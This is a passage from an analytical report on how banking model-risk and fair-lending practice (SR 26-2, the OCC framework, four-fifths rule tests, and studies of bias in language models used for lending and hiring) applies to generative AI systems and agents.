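A bank should still keep an inventory, but it should make one large change and list uses as well as models. McKinsey recommends this because the same language model may draft emails for one department and make decisions for another, and a single risk rating would understate the danger of the second use.

The OCC takes a similar view in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework issued on 4 November that its examiners can use to review a bank's AI. The title comes from the Trump administration's new official term for AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record what an agent is and isn't designed to do, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person has to step in. The framework restores the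 limits on use that NIST's advice on inventories largely left out. It also adds permissions, which weren't necessary for a card score because it couldn't act on its own.

Limits on use are probably the most reliable of the inherited methods, because they don't require anyone to predict what the model will do. In an example from the OCC (2026), a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents. In the refund example, a $200 limit on each refund still allows $20 million a day in refunds across 100,000 complaints. A second limit of $50,000 on the daily total would cap the loss from wrongful refunds, but it wouldn't help customers who are wrongly refused a refund.

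Narrowing the task also makes testing more informative. An agent that handles only duplicate charges will get a smaller range of complaints than one that answers any question about an account, so 300 test cases are more likely to resemble the complaints it handles in use. The bank gives up some of the technology's usefulness to get test results that better predict how the agent will perform.

Monitoring matters more for generative AI than it did for credit scores. Employees can grade a random sample of real complaints, which will resemble real use. Suppose they grade 500 a day. At an error rate of 1%, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one error on the first day. At 0.1%, the chance is only 39% on the first day and reaches 92% after five days, by which time the agent has made about 500 serious errors. Sampling therefore finds common errors quickly but rare ones slowly. According to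 Morrison Foerster, the OCC wants banks to consider both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. To catch those rare events, a bank would need alarms for particular dangers as well as a random sample.

Aldridge and Krawciw propose an alarm that tracks how strongly a system's choices respond to costs, without access to the inside of the model. For example, an agent might buy a service every day from one of two suppliers. Supplier A always charges $10, while supplier B charges $6 or $12 with equal probability. An agent that checks the prices buys from B when it charges $6 and from A otherwise, and pays $8 on average. An agent that ignores the day's prices would do best to buy from B every time, at an average of $9. The $1 difference is the regret, or the cost of ignoring the information.

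Measuring the regret exactly requires replaying the agent's decisions with different prices. But a company can compute the covariance between prices and choices, a standard measure of how two quantities move together, from its ordinary records. For supplier B, with a choice counted as 1 when the agent buys from B and 0 when it doesn't, it is

average of (price × choice) − average price × average choice = 3 − (9 × 0.5) = −1.5

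Supplier A's price never changes, so it adds nothing to the covariance. The size of the covariance, 1.5, is an upper bound on the regret, and Aldridge and Krawciw show that this always holds for systems that choose the cheapest option. If the figure fell from 1.5 to nearly zero after a vendor update, the agent's choices would no longer follow prices, and someone should find out why.

Tests of the alarm used synthetic data for trading and fraud detection. They show that a company could compute it, but not that it would catch a real failure in time. The alarm also needs decisions with recorded costs, so it might work for the refund agent's payments, but it would not work for checking the advice in the agent's replies.

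Monitoring has little value if nobody can stop the system. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) covers a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks. The study found that most banks were unprepared to stop or report an AI model that had gone wrong. The card score rarely needed an emergency stop, because it did nothing until someone applied for a card, and loan officers could decide applications without it.

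### Why SR 26-2 left generative AI out

When US supervisors replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI from the new guidance in a footnote, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers conventional statistical models and other kinds of AI. In the same footnote, supervisors tell banks to use their own risk management and governance to choose controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

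The new definition of a model would have excluded most chatbots anyway. The Federal Reserve's text defines a model as a "complex quantitative method" that produces quantitative estimates, so the footnote matters most for generative systems that do produce them. If a bank replaced its card score with a language model that rated applicants from 1 to 100, the guidance would no longer cover the rating, even though the language model is more opaque than the score it replaced. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

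Some of the new wording would suit changing systems better than SR 11-7 did. The agencies now say that how often a model needs validation depends partly on how often and how much it changes. They also accept that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, the bank should tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank could already apply both ideas to the refund agent, even though the agencies didn't write them for it.

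The guidance is also weaker than the old version. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's handbook booklet on the subject, which NIST's Playbook cites more often than any other banking document.

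Reactions were mixed. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes a shift to a more flexible, principles-based approach, and the American Bankers Association welcomed the room for innovation. According to the opinion article in American Banker, supervisors were right to remove a framework that didn't fit language models but wrong to put nothing in its place, and examiners will still ask how a bank monitors its agents and who challenges them. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) similarly argues that banks still have to face the risks. Two months before the change, Sharma had warned that abandoning SR 11-7 could create a regulatory vacuum and recommended revising it to include more continuous monitoring.

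The decision to wait is easier to defend than these critics allow. Detailed rules written in April could have been out of date by the autumn, and banks might have kept following them because examiners were still checking for compliance. But banks also need help with validation because the technology changes so quickly, and supervisors could have offered general principles without prescribing tests.

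### The missing request for information

The OCC said in April that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. It seems not to have appeared by early December.

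Meanwhile, examiners have been asking banks about AI in person. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that questions about AI had become part of routine examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October the questions covered banks' use of Chinese technology, their use of agents in cyber defence, and their ability to control increasingly autonomous systems. An examiner's questions can influence a bank as much as written guidance, but other banks and companies outside finance can't read them.

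Officials and former officials disagree about how much more is needed. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight of low-risk uses (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, thinks examiners already have usable tools (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026). State attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

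State supervisors have moved faster on practical advice. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them small.

The OCC's November framework then brought back model risk management for generative AI in a looser form. The OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 already covers the rest. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's position is that some model risk principles may be instructive, but banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to systems that change often, give varying answers or depend on a vendor's continuous updates. The refund agent presents the same difficulties.

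Model risk management is one of the framework's sixteen components, which also include privacy, cybersecurity and vendor risk. The framework sets no requirements for banks, and the OCC expects to keep changing it. The OCC says it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a person reviewed and approved it. Vendor risk may get firmer treatment in new guidance on outside suppliers. Federal agencies are consulting on that guidance and extended the deadline for comments in November (Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

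### Canada, Singapore and the UK

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), made the opposite choice. Like SR 11-7, its old guideline covered only models that produced quantitative estimates, but the revised version applies to any model that "processes input data to generate results", according to the law firm DWW. Some companies commenting on the draft found this too broad. OSFI replied in *Guideline E-23* that the breadth was intentional, and that institutions should match their effort to each model's risk rating. Others asked about low-risk uses such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, which shows that a broad definition can cover a lot of ordinary office work. OSFI also expects that self-learning models that make decisions autonomously may become common.

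Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), wrote separate guidelines for AI and avoided the argument about what counts as a model. The guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Digital Policy Alert). MAS's draft proposed testing, monitoring, change management and controls on outside suppliers, all in proportion to risk (law firm Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). It also proposed a 12-month transition period. The final version gives institutions 12 months for the rules on oversight but 24 for controls over an AI system's life cycle, which suggests that institutions found the technical work harder than setting up committees. In March, MAS and the country's banking association had also published practical handbooks, including one on guardrails for generative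 AI (Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*).

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out five principles for model risk management in its supervisory statement SS1/23. McKinsey says the PRA's formal definition of a model led banks to count more systems as models than before.

| Document | Treatment of generative AI | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Excluded; banks choose their own controls | April 2026 |
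| US, OCC examiner framework | Main subject, but no requirements for banks | November 2026 |
| Canada, E-23 | Included through a broad definition of a model | From May 2027 |
| Singapore, MAS guidelines | Included explicitly | From October 2027, with life-cycle controls from October 2028 |
| UK, SS1/23 | Depends on whether a system meets the PRA's definition of a model | Already in force |

A broad scope doesn't solve the technical problems. A Canadian bank will have to inventory the refund agent and rate its risk, but it will face the same difficulty with 300 clean tests as an American bank. Some supervisors seem to be preparing for failures that validation won't prevent. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

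### Few banks have validation methods for generative AI

McKinsey surveyed banks in Europe about what they had done to bring generative AI into model risk management.

| Step | Completed | In progress |
|---|---|---|
| Updated the definition of a model | 32% | 32% |
| Updated model governance | 29% | 36% |
| Set up a dedicated validation team | 25% | 14% |
| Wrote validation standards and procedures | 18% | 32% |
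| Gave developers guidelines and standards | 14% | 43% |
| Built dedicated validation tools | 4% | 43% |

Banks have made the most progress on steps that mainly require a policy document. More of them have a team to validate generative AI than have standards for validating it. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of banks out of 28, so the sample may have been about that small. If so, the 4% with dedicated tools is a single bank. McKinsey also sells advice on model risk management, so it has a commercial interest in reporting low figures.

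Weaker evidence from other parts of finance points the same way. Aldridge and Krawciw found that 88% of the finance professionals in a LinkedIn poll had no working governance framework for agents, but the respondents were self-selected. In regulatory filings, they found that 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal governance policy. Some of the others may have a policy they didn't mention, and having a policy doesn't show that a firm tests its systems.

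These surveys suggest limits to what banking-trained people can bring to AI companies. Validators who left banks in 2026 probably know how to keep an inventory, restrict a model's use and question its developers. But few will have validated a language-model agent using a method their bank had already found to work, and engineers at AI companies may well have more experience testing such systems.

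## Disparate-impact tests on language models: experiments and audits

When a bank replaces its credit score with a language model, its fair-lending analysts can begin testing more easily than its validators can. Validators want to know why the model makes its decisions, which nobody can fully explain. The basic fair-lending test requires only a list of decisions and each applicant's group, so it works on any system that approves or refuses people.

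### Calculating the adverse impact ratio

Suppose a bank approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio is

45% ÷ 60% = 0.75

This falls below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule. The rule takes no account of how many people applied, so analysts also check how easily chance could produce the gap. They divide the gap by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

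Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' approval rates, p is the approval rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. Analysts usually treat a z above about 2 as statistically significant. With 1,000 applicants in each group, z is about 6.7, so chance is not a believable explanation. With 40 in each group, z is about 1.3, and chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five.

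Suppose the developers find another model that approves 58% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The ratio rises to 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule, but with 1,000 applicants per group the gap still has a z-score of about 3.6. Because the rule ignores sample size, a small bank can fail it by chance, and a large bank can pass it with a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

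The ratio also depends on whether it compares approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the approval ratio is 0.92, which would usually raise no concern, but the second group is refused five times as often. None of these figures proves unlawful discrimination. A low ratio is only a reason to look further, and the lender can still justify the model.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

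A bank that wants to find a less discriminatory model before a challenger does might train 200 versions of its credit-scoring model, varying the inputs, the settings and the random starting point. Perhaps 30 of them predict default about as well as the original. Their scores for individual applicants will differ, and some will have a smaller gap between groups. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, because of multiplicity, a fairer alternative is available in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that companies should have a duty to make a reasonable effort to find one.

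The bank should test its chosen model on applicants whose data it used neither to train nor to choose the model, because the best of 30 candidate models probably owes some of its lead to luck. Such a test is harder to run on a challenger's model in court. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out that a challenger can build an alternative after seeing both the bank's old data and the list of people who applied later, which leaves no unseen data to test it on.

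Laufer and colleagues prove that if no two applicants are identical, some rule will always have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new. One such rule approves everyone in the old data who repaid, then approves every new applicant. No judge would accept it, but nothing clearly separates this rule from a flexible model that has memorised its data. They conclude that a court can't rely on measured performance alone and has to ask whether the alternative is reasonable, partly by comparing its complexity with the original's.

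Differences in repayment rates also limit the ratio an accurate model can reach. Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people and get a ratio of 0.75, failing the four-fifths rule. To reach 0.8 while still approving everyone who would repay, it would have to approve 64% of the second group, including four people in every hundred who would default. Real models make many mistakes, so they have room to improve. Laufer and colleagues find that models with smaller gaps between groups exist in most reasonable settings.

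Laufer and colleagues show that searching for less discriminatory models is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time. This gives a lender little reason not to search, since it needs only a better model, not the best possible one. In their experiments on real datasets, generating random alternatives sometimes reduced the gap between groups on new data without making the model less useful.

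A company that rents a language model can't train 200 versions of it, but it can compare vendors, reword the instructions, remove details from the file or move the approval cut-off, then test each combination in the same way. This search is cheaper than it was for a credit score, though nobody can predict which changes will help.

### Employment law came first

Nearly all of the test began in employment law, though it is often associated with lending. As the CFPB recounts, lending law drew on the employment case *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) as well as *Griggs*. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court added a chance for the challenger to propose an alternative. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978.

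Those guidelines also have their own version of validation. An employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact must do a formal validation study to show that the procedure relates to the job, according to an article on Mondaq, which republishes legal commentary. Employers had this duty 22 years before the OCC's first bulletin on validating models. An AI company that tests its hiring software for adverse impact and checks that the software predicts good work may therefore have taken neither practice from banks.

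Lenders contributed the practice of applying the disparate-impact test to statistical models at scale. Their analysts routinely search for alternative scoring models and work with estimates of race. The best-known method for estimating race came from health researchers at the RAND Corporation, but lenders and their regulators made it a standard tool for auditing decisions.

### Housing adverts and hiring tools

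In June 2022 the US Justice Department brought a disparate-impact claim under housing law against Meta, which owns Facebook. It accused the company of letting its software choose who saw housing adverts partly by race and sex. Meta settled the case by paying a civil penalty of $115,054, ending a tool that found advertisers people similar to their existing customers, and agreeing to build a system to narrow the gap between the people eligible to see an advert and the people who saw it.

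People don't apply to see adverts, so instead of approval rates, Meta's settlement over housing adverts compared the eligible audience with the people who saw each advert. If women made up 50% of the eligible audience but 58% of the people who saw the advert, the difference would be 8 percentage points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep this difference to 10 points or less for 91.7% of housing adverts by sex and for 81% by race, which it estimated much as a fair-lending analyst would. An outside reviewer checked the results, and a court was to supervise the settlement until June 2026. The case shows that a company can adapt the disparate-impact test to a system with no approvals, as long as somebody can define the eligible group.

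Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has banned employers from using automated hiring or promotion tools without a recent independent bias audit. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), employers must notify candidates and publish a summary with impact ratios for each group, and penalties start at $500. The auditor calculates each ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although that result could help a rejected candidate's legal case.

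Few employers published audits at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers may have been exempt, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. When the state comptroller reviewed enforcement in December 2025, the auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one.

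*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the audit rules don't specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. If the tool ranks candidates fairly but a manager then interviews only men, an audit of the tool alone won't detect the discrimination.

For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the published ratio is 1.0, even if men hold all of the top ten places. An employer that interviews only the top ten would then interview no women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be zero.

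Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report further problems with data quality and with the groups the audits cover. Their company sells audit software, so it benefits from demand for better audits, but other researchers have described the same weaknesses. New York took a test that works reasonably well in banks, where an examiner might look at the results, and applied it to employers, whose results hardly anyone checks.

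### Language models that decide on loans

Most experiments on language models measure something slightly different from the adverse impact ratio. Researchers give the model two copies of the same application, changing only a detail linked to race or sex. This is close to a test for disparate treatment, because it shows whether the model treats otherwise identical applicants differently. A model could pass every such test and still have a low adverse impact ratio if, for example, it marked everyone down equally for employment gaps and women had more of them.

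The paired design is very sensitive, though. Suppose a model decides 1,000 pairs, refusing only the minority version in 60 and only the white version in 20. The other 920 pairs get matching decisions and say nothing about bias. McNemar's test uses just the 80 that differ:

z = (60 − 20) ÷ √(60 + 20) ≈ 4.5

The gap in approvals is only 4 percentage points. With approval rates near 50% and two separate groups of 1,000 applicants, that gap would give a z-score of about 1.8. Researchers can give a language model the same file twice if it has no record of the first, but this is harder with a loan officer, who might recognize the file.

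In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen and colleagues used 1,000 real loan records to create 6,000 applications, varying the applicant's stated race and credit score. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, recommended denials more often and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gaps were largest for people with low credit scores. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap. If that result held generally, companies could address such disparities at little cost by changing the prompt.

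It doesn't hold generally. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues ran a larger experiment in *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) on four small open models, none of which was told any applicant's race. They took real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They then made a copy of each application, changing only the neighbourhood's income level and minority percentage to those of a mostly white area of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The models judged both versions in all 8,373 pairs under four sets of instructions, making 267,936 decisions.

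Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. Converting some of the largest gaps in refusals into approval rates gives these adverse impact ratios:

| Model | Neighbourhoods | Approved, minority version | Approved, white version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hispanic, New York | 45.3% | 66.0% | 0.69 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Hispanic, New York | 49.6% | 62.7% | 0.79 |
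| Qwen2.5-7B | Black, New York | 31.3% | 37.5% | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | Black, Illinois | 50.2% | 52.5% | 0.96 |

The first two would fail the four-fifths rule, even though each pair describes the same applicant with the same finances. Qwen would pass, although its gap is still statistically significant.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested three instructions meant to reduce bias. They asked the models to comply with fair-lending law, to ignore the neighbourhood, or to act as a fair-lending examiner. Telling Llama-3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but the same instruction slightly widened Qwen's. Telling Llama-3.1 to act as an examiner raised its gap to 14.1 points, and asking Qwen to comply with the law raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. A company would have to test any such instruction on its own model.

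The models also had to give reasons for each refusal, chosen from the nine standard reasons that US mortgage lenders report. Mistral's decisions looked almost fair, but when it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the white ones. Applicants can't correct or dispute a reason listed only as "other". The finance-trained Llama model cited credit history more often in some minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history. The instructions against bias made the gap in the use of "other" more common.

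The paper's strongest argument is that an adverse impact ratio would miss all of this. The argument also applies to human lenders, since federal researchers had already found that applicants of colour were more likely than comparable white applicants to be given "other" as the reason.

The size of the gaps is less certain. The prompt included the neighbourhood's minority percentage, which a careful lender would leave out. It also omitted the credit score, which every lender would include, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would in practice. Real lenders had refused all the applications, so many were probably borderline. Agarwal and colleagues also used a text format that three of the models were not trained on, which may have weakened the instructions against bias. They did not test any frontier system.

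*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses fuller applications that include credit scores, arranged in 1,500 pairs that differ in whether the applicant has a typically Black or typically white name. As the title indicates, it is about models whose decisions look fair but whose internals still carry bias. If that is right, a model that passes a test might still make biased decisions when the prompt changes, and the developer would have a reason to examine its internals as well as its decisions.

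### Language models that screen job applicants

Hiring experiments disagree about which groups language models disfavour. An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had several models score about 361,000 invented CVs. The models scored women higher and Black men lower than otherwise similar candidates. The differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. If half of the favoured group got through, a three-point gap would give a selection-rate ratio of 0.94, far above the four-fifths threshold, but it could still affect tens of thousands of people if a vendor screened millions.

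Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that bias depended on how realistic the task was. With simple prompts, instructions against bias worked. When they added a real company's name, a description of its culture and a demand for only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, the opposite of the mortgage results. The pattern appeared in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as in small open models.

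Prompt instructions didn't reliably help in these realistic settings. Karvonen and Marks had more success when they found and neutralised the patterns inside the open models that corresponded to race and sex, which kept the gaps below 2.5% and usually below 1%. A company that rents a model usually can't do this, because it has no access to the internals. Neither a bank's fair-lending team nor an employer's lawyers would have known how to do it, so here AI researchers have improved on the tools that came from older fields.

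People don't necessarily correct a model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 participants to choose job candidates with the help of recommendations that the researchers had biased. Participants followed strongly biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. This weakens the common defence that a human makes the final decision, and it is relevant to New York audits that examine only the tool.

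*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes checking each decision by changing the applicant's details to see whether the decision changes, then sending suspicious cases to a person for review. The auditors would hold data on race and sex separately so that the hiring model never saw it. This could help candidates whose unfair treatment doesn't show up in a group average. But Wilson's experiment suggests that reviewers should see the case without the model's recommendation, at least at first.

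### Agents that pass one at a time

Suppose a lender gives three agents one job each: checking documents, screening for fraud, and deciding on credit. At every stage, applicants from one group get through at 90% of the other group's rate. Each agent passes the four-fifths rule. The ratio for the whole process is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

and the lender fails it. The Uniform Guidelines already tell employers to look at the overall result of a selection process as well as its parts, so lawyers were aware of this problem long before anyone built an agent.

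A paper from the Santander bank's AI laboratory describes a less obvious version. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, consider two groups who are equally creditworthy, one of which has thin credit files. Each agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

cautious score = estimated creditworthiness − (caution × uncertainty)

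In the simulation, uncertainty is 0.30 for the first group and 0.65 for the thin-file group. Suppose a typical applicant from each group has an estimated creditworthiness of 0.5, and the pass mark is 0.3. When caution is 0.3, they score 0.41 and 0.305, and both get the loan. When caution rises to 0.6, they score 0.32 and 0.11, and only the applicant from the first group gets the loan.

The bank checks whether each agent gives equal decisions to applicants with equal cautious scores. Every agent does, so they all pass. In the simulation, 200 agents become more cautious in response to the same reports of losses, and the gap in approval rates grows from 5 to 41 percentage points while every agent continues to pass. When a central monitor tracks the total gap and restricts the most cautious agents, the gap stays at about 5 points.

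De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues say that they invented the figures to show a mechanism and that the monitor is idealised. It knows everyone's group and acts without delay, which no real bank could manage. A simpler objection is that any one of these agents would discriminate by itself, and an ordinary adverse impact ratio would reveal it. The agents pass because the check is weak, and their number has little to do with it. The three-agent chain is a better example of a problem that appears only when the system is examined as a whole.

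The practical lesson of both examples is to measure the final decision. Fair-lending analysts have always done this because the law is about what happened to the applicant. AI developers usually test one model at a time and don't see the systems their customers build from it.

### When there is nothing to count

When a language model doesn't approve or refuse anyone, the ratio has no numerator. The denominator can also be missing. If a recruiter asks an assistant to suggest ten people for a job, nobody has applied and nobody knows whom the model passed over. Even when employers have application files, the developer that supplies the model doesn't see them.

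Not knowing who belongs to which group also distorts the results. If the bank that approved 60% and 45% of two equally large groups guesses each person's group correctly 80% of the time, it will measure approval rates of 57% and 48%, because a fifth of the people it places in each group belong to the other. The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so a bank that should fail the test passes. Lenders can base their guesses on surnames and addresses, but a chatbot's developer may have only an email address and what the user chooses to mention.

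Fair-lending methods compare outcomes between groups, so they can't detect harms that affect every group equally. A chatbot that gives everyone the same dangerous medical advice has a disparate-impact ratio of exactly 1, and so does a system that would help anyone attack a power grid. A clean bias audit is therefore no evidence that a frontier system is safe.

Developers have built other measures for open-ended use. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI kept the request the same and changed the user's name, then used a second model to classify whether the two answers differed in a way that reflected a harmful stereotype. Such differences appeared in roughly one case in a thousand overall, and more often in creative tasks such as writing a story. This is another paired test, but it compares the text of the answers instead of approval decisions. The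 result depends on what the second model classifies as a stereotype, and a name provides only some of the information about a user that a long conversation reveals.

Another common measure is BBQ, a set of questions that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A typical item describes an older and a younger person and asks which one struggled with a phone, without giving enough information to tell. A model that names the older person has relied on a stereotype. Anthropic has published BBQ results with its models, along with tests of whether the models treat requests from opposing political sides alike. The discrimination laws that banks follow mostly don't cover political views, so the political tests address a different concern, about influence on public debate.

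These measures can cover far more uses than the adverse impact ratio, but they have no agreed threshold, like the four-fifths rule, for how many stereotyped answers are too many. A bad score also doesn't oblige the developer to justify the model or look for an alternative. Fair lending offers little guidance on what to measure in a conversation, but its three-step argument could still be useful once there is a result, because it gives the developer something to do about it.

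### The law in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rules the test is based on. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The OCC then removed disparate impact from its guidance for examiners and paused fair-lending examinations until early 2026, according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*. Other agencies followed, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* and National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026).

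| Area | Federal change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | CFPB's removal of the effects test took effect on 21 July 2026 | Bans on intentional discrimination, state laws; two lawsuits challenge the change |
| Employment | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) dropped its disparate-impact cases in 2025 | The statute; workers can still sue |
| Housing | The housing department proposed removing its rules in January 2026 | The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling |
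| Federally funded programmes | Justice Department repealed its provisions in December 2025 | Bans on intentional discrimination |
| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission gave up such claims in August 2026 | Cases about intentional discrimination in credit |

The Justice Department has also attacked the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. On 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. Its main objection, which the CFPB also raised about lenders, is that fear of a low ratio leads to decisions based on race. It also wants challengers to show that any alternative would be equally effective for the business. The opinion binds only the EEOC, and the Guidelines have not been rescinded.

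The objection has some force, since an employer could reach 0.8 by adding points for one group, which would be disparate treatment. The search for a less discriminatory model is meant to avoid this, because the new model doesn't use race as an input and applies the same rule to everyone. But the bank that prefers the 58% and 50% model does so after looking at results by race, and the courts have not settled how far a company may go in doing that. Requiring equal effectiveness would also rule out an alternative that narrowed the gap a great deal but predicted default very slightly worse.

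States are moving the other way. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, employment and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The lenders' association AFSA reports in its *September White Paper* (2026) that Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened disparate-impact liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled.

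New Jersey's rule covers automated decision tools, and the mortgage lenders suing over it say it goes further than federal law ever did. By their account, which Romero summarises, a challenger may rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants and need not show that a gap is statistically meaningful. If they are right, the bank with 40 applicants per group could face a claim over a gap that chance might easily explain. The lender would also have to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. Laufer's results suggest this is close to impossible, so the lender could realistically show only that it had searched well for one.

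Companies now have to decide whether to keep testing. In *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact*, Reed Smith predicts that some employers will be tempted to cut back on four-fifths calculations and studies of alternatives. Husch Blackwell advises lenders to keep measuring outcomes, partly because the figures can reveal intentional discrimination or a variable that stands in for race. Both firms sell this kind of advice, but for language models it is safer to keep testing. If a model refuses the same applicant after a change of name in an experiment, that is evidence of different treatment, which every federal agency still says it will pursue.

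## Can the harm be stated as a loss? Estimates from banks and frontier AI

A fair-lending test can show that a system treats one group worse than another, but it doesn't measure the total damage. Risk managers usually estimate that by multiplying the likelihood of an event by the loss it would cause. The result puts very different dangers on one scale, so a bank can compare stolen cards with a flooded data centre, but someone has to decide whose losses to include.

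### Whose losses count as model risk

When the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7 in 2011, its covering letter listed financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to a bank's reputation as possible results of model risk, all of which are harms to the bank. But the definition of model risk referred only to "adverse consequences", which left room to argue that harm to customers counted too. The mention of reputation supported that argument, because if newspapers reported that a bank had rejected thousands of reliable applicants because of a faulty credit card score, its reputation could suffer even if it had lost no money on loans.

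In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies define model risk more narrowly, as the potential for "adverse financial consequences associated with models", and they have dropped reputation from their examples. This fits a wider policy, since the Federal Reserve announced in June 2025 that it would no longer consider reputational risk in its bank examinations. Under the new definition, harm to the refused applicants counts as model risk only if it costs the bank money, for example through a lawsuit, a fine or lost business.

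The new definition is also broader in one respect. SR 11-7 covered decisions based on incorrect or misused outputs, while the new wording covers decisions based on any output, so it could include a loss from a sound model that was used properly.

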